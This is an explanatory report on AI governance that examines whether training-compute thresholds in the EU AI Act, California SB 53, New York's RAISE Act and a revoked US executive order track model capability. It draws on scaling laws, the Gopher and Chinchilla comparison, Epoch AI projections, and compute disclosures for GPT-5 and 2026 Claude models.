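# Whether Compute Thresholds Capture What AI Systems Can Do

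## What a compute threshold counts and why it was expected to track capability

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a law or safety policy places extra duties on an AI model's developer, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. It is nearly always measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10^26. The count is a proxy for what the model can do, which is harder to measure. Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models early, preferably before release, and a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts. The usefulness of a threshold therefore depends on how closely the count tracks capability.

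### Operations, tokens and parameters

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion of them. People often confuse this count with a speed because chip makers rate their chips in operations per second, written FLOPS or FLOP/s. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare the count to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's rating is then the car's speed. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, can do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at 312 trillion per second. At that rate, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

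A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its parameters. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces the next token through multiplications and additions that combine its parameters with numbers representing the text so far. Training adjusts the parameters until the output is good.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of real text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024). A pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training addresses this with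 examples of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for answers or actions that succeed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes RL as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The parameters stay fixed, but the model still performs operations to generate each token. A training total usually leaves these operations out.

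### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model and its data. For each token, training runs a forward pass, in which the model computes its guess, and a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. The backward pass has two things to compute, each about as costly as the forward pass: the correction for each parameter, and the error signal to hand back to the preceding layer of the network. That makes four more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out this reasoning (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models), and for language models it gives a rule that fits on one line:

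training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the same rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure the Llama Team reported.

The calculation needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, because only the active parameters add to the compute. Trinity Large, one of the open models for which *ÜberWeb* (2026) tabulates training compute, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

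The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, has a combined rating of 10^19 operations per second. If it runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of its rated speed, it performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Both the chip speed and the 40% are realistic. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the rating of Nvidia's H100 as 989 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

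The two methods agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. A gap that size matters only for models close to the threshold. The study proposed that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI considers its estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 when the developer has disclosed enough, but only to within a factor of about 31, in either direction, when it has to infer the hardware and training time, as it does for GPT-4.

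### Which operations belong in the total

People who agree on how to calculate training compute still disagree about which stages to include. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, that later stages added little compute (usually around 1% of the pretraining total, and at most about 14% in any large case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune the same model so many times that recounting would be a nuisance. The recitals of the AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

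Erben and colleagues also favoured a wide count, which would include any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training data that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation. RL for language models is partly similar, since the model must write out many attempts before any can be rewarded.

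The amount of compute used for post-training has also grown. In 2025, Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training used roughly 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning. They said they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier.

### Why the total was expected to predict ability

The case for counting operations rests on an empirical regularity. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the token that did come next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training grows, and researchers call such curves scaling laws. Kaplan and several colleagues had shown one over many orders of magnitude in 2020. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million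 to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The N term is the penalty for limited model size, and the D term is the penalty for limited training data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Each doubling of N or D shrinks its penalty by a fixed proportion. If α were one third, eight times as many parameters would halve the size penalty, and another eightfold increase would halve it again. Because returns diminish predictably, a developer can train a set of small models, fit the curve and forecast the loss of a far larger run before paying for it.

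Heim and Koessler's regulatory argument is that training compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. They added that, for a given training method, a developer cannot reduce the operation count to stay below a threshold without ending up with a weaker model, but can easily lower a test score on purpose. None of the correlations is perfect, and they called compute "a very crude proxy for risk", useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look and for little else.

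The step from loss to ability is the weak one. Heim and Koessler list tasks on which larger models did worse, at least for a while, and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly while loss improved gradually. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in late 2026 that loss itself be used as a yardstick for limits on AI. He wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a "stunning" range of abilities followed from this one measure, but that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task.

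Under favourable conditions, capability does rise with compute, as expected. The three Llama 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were each trained on around 15 trillion tokens, so their compute rises with their size, from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Llama Team tabulated 16 test results for them, and on 15 the scores rise in the same order. The exception is a test of finding planted facts in a long text, where all three models scored above 97%, leaving little room for differences. However, the Llama Team used the largest model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, so part of the smaller models' capability comes from operations that the 6 × parameters × tokens figure does not include.

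### Gopher and Chinchilla

Gopher and Chinchilla, two language models from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, are the classic demonstration that models trained with the same total compute can differ in capability. Gopher came first, in 2021. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The usual approach then was to make the model as large as possible and keep the amount of data the same. This followed the 2020 scaling study, which recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

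Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this advice was wrong. The earlier study had used the same training schedule for every model and had taken the losses of short runs from points partway through long ones. Those losses were worse than properly scheduled short runs would have achieved, which made increasing model size look better than increasing data. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to each run, the best split of added compute between size and data was nearly even. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of various sizes on each, and found that the loss had a clear minimum at one size per budget. The other two analyses gave much the same split. A tenfold increase in compute should go into a model about three times bigger, trained on about three times more data.

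For Gopher's training compute, this implied a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla, built at the upper end of that range, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training totals of 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broader collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only four tasks. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it cheaper to run.

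The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and there is only one such pair at full scale. But a threshold near 5 × 10^23 would not have distinguished the two models.

The Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter is meant only to minimise loss for a given amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers now often train small models far beyond that ratio because small models cost less to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The table below compares it and the larger Llama models with the older models.

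| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 83.6% |
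| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% |

All the scores come from the version of the test that shows the model five worked examples first. The Llama models were scored after post-training, while the models in the Chinchilla comparison had none, so small differences between the 2022 and 2024 rows mean little.

### Effective compute and effective capability

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. It is the number of operations an older method would have needed to reach the same result. If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the older method's terms. Chinchilla's effective compute relative to Gopher's method is the number of operations that method would have needed to match Chinchilla, which is certainly more than Gopher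 used.

Heim and Koessler rank effective compute above raw compute as an indicator of risk, but set it aside because it is much harder to measure. Researchers have to establish the conversion factor by training models with both the old method and the new one, and Erben and colleagues describe such experiments as prohibitively expensive. Rough conversions exist for particular improvements. Heim and Koessler cite research estimating that post-training techniques are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, although the techniques themselves add few operations. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a standard set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute.

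Effective capability is what a system can accomplish in use, with the tools, working time and other systems that people give it. Heim and Koessler distinguish a model, which is the parameters and code, from a system, which also includes everything around the model, such as the interface and any calls to other software or models. The same model can be used in a chat window that answers in a second or in a program that lets it run code for hours, and its training compute is the same in both cases.

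Judging whether a compute figure captures a system's ability therefore requires knowing which operations the figure includes, what the system could do in use, and what else contributed to that ability. For Chinchilla, the figure covered pretraining, ability was measured by test scores, and the factor left out was how the compute budget was divided between model size and data. For the small mathematics model, the factor left out was good training material, which required almost no FLOP.

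### Ranking, level and constancy

People who argue about compute thresholds often run together three different questions, and the answer to one says little about the others.

Training compute mostly ranks models correctly by capability within one family built by one team at one time, as the Llama results show. It does not separate Gopher from Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of compute but differ in capability. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best for picking out the few most advanced models at a given moment. A regulator with that aim needs only a ranking, and even a noisy one will do, provided the most advanced models really are the ones trained with the most compute.

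The table ranks models but gives no fixed rate for converting compute into ability. A rule meant to catch every model that can, say, help with a cyberattack would need to specify how much compute goes with that ability. From the 8-billion to the 70-billion Llama, nine times more compute raised the MMLU score by 14 points. From there to the largest, six times more compute added fewer than 4, in part because the test was running out of questions that the models still got wrong. Compute and test scores can be calibrated against each other. When a developer keeps its compute figures secret, Epoch AI fits curves of test scores against compute for models whose totals it knows, then uses the secret model's scores to estimate its likely compute. For leading language models of 2024, it restricted the fit to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better, which implies that the conversion holds only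 among models of similar efficiency. The European Commission also acknowledges limits to the measure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Better methods raise the capability that a given amount of compute produces, but a threshold set in law stays the same unless someone amends it. The models in the top four rows of the table differ in compute by a factor of at most about 2.5, yet their MMLU scores rose from 43.9% to 69.4% over four years. Some of that gain comes from somewhat larger compute totals and from post-training, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than Chinchilla with a ninth of the parameters and only a little more compute. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute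 and risk to be gradual, and advised regulators to keep revising the threshold as methods improved.

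## Laws that draw the line at 10^25 or 10^26 operations

Four sets of rules have tied legal duties to the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Three American measures set it at 10^26: a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. The rules also differ in which operations a developer must count and in the legal consequences of exceeding the threshold.

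| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What the developer adds up | What crossing the line brings | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Operations used in training | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
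| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, RL and other material changes | Public reports and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Safety protocols and incident reports | Signed December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |

### The European presumption

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into their own products) with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with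 more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless the company shows otherwise.

Companies must estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts, because that is when they set aside the computing power. A company whose estimate is over the line has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its calculation. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep counting. The Commission treats anything the company later does to the model as part of the same model's life, so extra training can carry it over the line after release. Once a model is over the line, the company must evaluate it, including through organised attempts to make it misbehave. The company must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

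In exceptional cases, a company can argue that its model does not belong in the class, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the architecture and data. Safeguards do not help its case, though they count towards the company's other duties. Those duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not regard "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability, and it will consider how far a model's total exceeds 10^25 operations. A company whose model is just over the threshold should therefore find it easier to have the model excluded as the leading models improve.

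The European Commission can also put a model below the line into the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, whom it chose partly for their expertise in measuring compute. The company may ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions it had sent in late August about their safety measures. Receiving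 such questions does not imply a breach. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's threshold did not change when a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. The copy of Article 51 at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10^25 operations and directs the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes. An internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts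 and national governments had been asking for an update, but the Commission had still not committed to one in April, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### What goes into the European total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes reinforcement learning and much of the computing used to generate synthetic training data. If a company builds a model by merging the parameters of existing models, it also has to count the computing that went into those.

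When calculating the legal total, companies may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, the training of helper models (such as the reward models that grade answers during RL) and any research that improved the final model only through what people learned from it. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, finds a better training recipe, and then trains its product with 8 × 10^24. The legal total is 8 × 10^24, below the 10^25 line, although the product would have been weaker without the experiments. Excluding research makes administrative sense, since nobody could say which experiment contributed to which model, but it leaves out the compute that produces algorithmic progress.

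Estimates may be off by 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could really have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission uses a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed number would disadvantage people who modify large models.

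Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute, and the small mathematics model's jump in scores took about 2%. Both are far below one-third, so a company making changes of that size would have no new duties under this test. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It says a modifier becomes a provider when the change in a model's abilities or risk is significant. The one-third figure is only an indication of when that happens, but it is the figure companies will check.

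### The American lines

The 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the models' parameters and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A separate provision covered large computing clusters, whether or not anyone had trained a model on them. The order was revoked in January 2025, a month before Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26.

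California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do. Developers cannot rebut this classification, and officials cannot designate exceptions. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and RL. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and handle catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend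 changes, but only the legislature can make them.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computation cost more than $100 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

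### The case for a first filter, and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler want a count of operations to decide only which models regulators examine. A model over the line would trigger a notification and an evaluation, and the evaluation would determine any further requirements. They argue that no other measure has the same combination of advantages for this purpose. The total is a single number that costs little to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and they also tend to come from developers with bigger budgets, so the rule spares small developers. Capability test results and user numbers are closer to what regulators care about, but neither exists when training begins.

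Sara Hooker wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), while leading the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that develops language models and so had a stake in the matter. The paper challenges both the link between compute and ability and the link between ability and risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) condenses it for policymakers.

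Cohere's main evidence on ability is that small models often beat large ones. It lists the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, which lost to Cohere's own 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, and Falcon 180B, which lost to the smallest Llama 3. But the laws count operations, and a model with many parameters can be trained with relatively few operations. BLOOM was trained on only about 370 billion tokens, which by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule makes a little under 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly half the total of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so BLOOM's loss is not evidence against a compute threshold. Falcon's loss does count against one, because Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, for about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the Llama model that beat it some seven months later.

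Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that compute tracks ability for a given method, and that better methods weaken this relationship gradually. A fivefold change in seven months is not very gradual, though Falcon seems to have had unusually little ability for its compute. A better defence is that both models were well below 10^25, and misranking models far from the threshold does no harm. A model below the threshold that matched those above it would be a problem.

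Another of Cohere's examples fails for a different reason. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips. The comparison shows how much faster graphics chips are at this kind of work, but gives little indication of how many operations the task took.

The second link is harder to defend. Cohere points out that a model's risk depends on what data it learned from, what safety training it had and where people use it, and training compute doesn't measure any of these. Cohere contrasts compute with the weight thresholds that doctors use for newborns, where the connection between weight and harm is direct and well documented. Heim and Koessler accept most of this criticism and agree that some large models will be harmless and some small ones dangerous. They reply that a filter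 can be crude if closer examination follows.

That is a good answer for false alarms, and companies in the EU can contest the presumption. It is a much weaker answer for models the filter misses, because nobody then examines them more closely. Heim and Koessler expect other kinds of regulation to cover some of those models. Of the four rules, only the AI Act also lets officials designate a general-purpose model below the line.

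Cohere also complained that there was no settled way to count training operations. Heim and Koessler thought the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% error would equal only about ten weeks of growth. That argument holds when leading models quickly pass the threshold, but it is weaker when they stay near it, and some of the strongest recent models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. When models are close to a threshold, the rules on which operations to include can determine which models the law covers.

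Outside checks of training compute are also possible in principle but have been limited in practice. Epoch AI could find or estimate training compute for 44 of the 70 notable new models of 2023. A cloud provider could do better for models trained on its machines, but it can't check those that companies train on their own hardware.

Heim and Koessler's point that cutting operations weakens a model holds if the method stays the same. But the European exceptions leave some ways of making a model more capable uncounted, and a company could use them to game the threshold. This would be hard to detect, because companies also move effort from the final run into research just to save money.

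### How many models cross the line

In July 2024, Cohere worried that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. For the 10^25 threshold, that worry was out of date within the month, when Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Since then, the concern has been that too many models will meet the thresholds.

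Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above each threshold through 2030. It estimated the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then distributed the other models below that run in the pattern seen since 2010, with a few large models and a long tail of small ones, and drew samples to count how many exceeded each threshold. The median scenario continues existing trends, with the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold each year. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls once the clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy.

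| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | New models in 2030 within a tenth of the largest run | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

These figures include only models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they are widely cited or expensive, and that it expects to have a public compute estimate. They leave out many models well below the leading edge. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and fewer than half counted as notable. Epoch AI also counts training runs, so it treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. The Commission would also treat them as one model.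 The inputs involve a fair amount of judgement. Epoch AI asked 13 of its own staff for forecasts, and it lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the first versions implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

It is hard to tell how 2026 compares with the projection, because companies disclose few compute totals. Bertuzzi wrote in April that people expected tens of models to pass the European line within months. The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies also suggest a large field, but they don't show how many of those companies have a model above 10^25. The leading models that stayed under 10^26 are a reason to doubt the aggressive scenario and perhaps the median. The projection assumes that the largest training runs keep growing and that other runs grow with them. That assumption fails when a company gets a better model from a smaller run, which doesn't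 make regulators' work any easier.

### Biological sequence models

The executive order also set a second threshold, a thousand times lower at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or proteins. These models learn to predict missing or following letters, much as a language model predicts tokens. Because all of its training goes into one subject, such a model can be among the best in the world at its task with an amount of compute that would be small for a chatbot.

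ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about a tenth of the European threshold, a hundredth of the American one, and ten times the special threshold for biology. Its developers used it to design a working fluorescent protein that differed greatly from any they could find in nature.

No rule in force covers a model that can only produce protein sequences on the basis of its operation count. California's definition covers only models designed for general output. In Europe, a model must meet a lower threshold for general-purpose models before the question of systemic risk arises. The Commission's working test is a total above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to produce language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (July 2026) gives the same figure. The Commission's examples of models out of scope include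 a weather model and a chess model, each with 10^24 FLOP. A protein-sequence model would presumably be out of scope too.

Hooker's argument is strongest for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model from the Arc Institute, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data as a precaution. Including them would have barely changed the operation count but might have raised the risk considerably. A threshold of 10^23 operations is not an obvious place to draw the line either, since AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system behind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, needed far fewer. Heim and Koessler would leave small specialised models to other regulation. The 10^23 threshold was an attempt to do that in US federal policy, but it was revoked with the rest of the executive order.

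### Moving the line, or adding to it

One way to keep a threshold from becoming outdated is to define it relative to the largest training run at the time. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, but only 11 new models that year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. A regulator with a small staff could oversee the second group much more easily.

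A threshold that rises with the largest training run would stop covering older models. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a model that led the field falls below a tenth of the leader's compute after about 18 months, though it can still be misused in the same ways. A developer planning a run would also need to know how much compute its rivals have used, which they keep secret. The AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but its compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

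It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better methods produce more capable models with the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise it: experience may show that models of a given size are safer than people feared, cheaper computing will bring ever smaller organisations over a fixed line, and society may get better at withstanding attacks and accidents. The same trend can lead people to recommend opposite changes, depending on whether they want the threshold to mark a level of danger or to pick out the leading few companies.

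California's revenue test keeps universities and young companies from taking on the full set of duties just because cheaper computing lets them cross the compute threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train one of the strongest models in the world and still have revenue far below $500 million. Under SB 53, it would owe only the lighter duties and would not have to publish a framework.

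The remaining option is to test the capabilities of models that pass the compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler propose, possibly with a second trigger for models with very many users. The AI Act comes closest to this, since it allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the threshold, and test results count when a company contests its classification. This approach depends on tests that people can trust, but the Commission's own guidelines warn that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent.

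## Stronger models trained with less computing: GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026

For several years, each new whole-numbered model in OpenAI's GPT series used roughly a hundred times more training compute than the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, ended that pattern. It probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Both cases cast doubt on the assumption that the most advanced models are trained with the most compute.

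### The estimate for GPT-5

OpenAI has not published the total training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5 but that the exact numbers were uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 that followed the old trend would have used about 10^27 FLOP in pretraining, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts GPT-4.5 about ten times above GPT-4, so somewhere near 10^26. Epoch AI's estimates for undisclosed runs have an error factor of about 31, so GPT-4.5 could be above or below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

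Much of Epoch AI's case concerns why OpenAI would have chosen a smaller run. New methods of post-training had begun to produce far larger gains than more pretraining. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer, because large models are slow to work through the huge number of practice tasks involved. It would also have needed more experiments and more good training material than OpenAI had. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time. This explanation is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the run would be.

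The difference in ability is better documented. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits one ability score per model to results on 38 benchmarks. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The best available models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5, which was released less than six months earlier. Some of that lead comes from the compute GPT-5 uses for each answer at the high setting, which training totals don't include.

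GPT-5 was an extreme case of an existing trend. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the industry's largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the models that used more than three times GPT-4's compute, did not clearly beat its rivals' best models.

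### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had pushed the frontier, and that many took far fewer. Kaplan gave the same information that day in the article on pretraining loss. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports from McCandlish's follow-up that the figure includes post-training and RL, which a developer could leave out to make such a figure look small.

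The word "most" allows exceptions, and they may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of commercial models from their prices and the available hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. If that is right, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5.2, but misses a group of slightly weaker models. These estimates are guesses. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 and had to lower that figure substantially after the disclosure.

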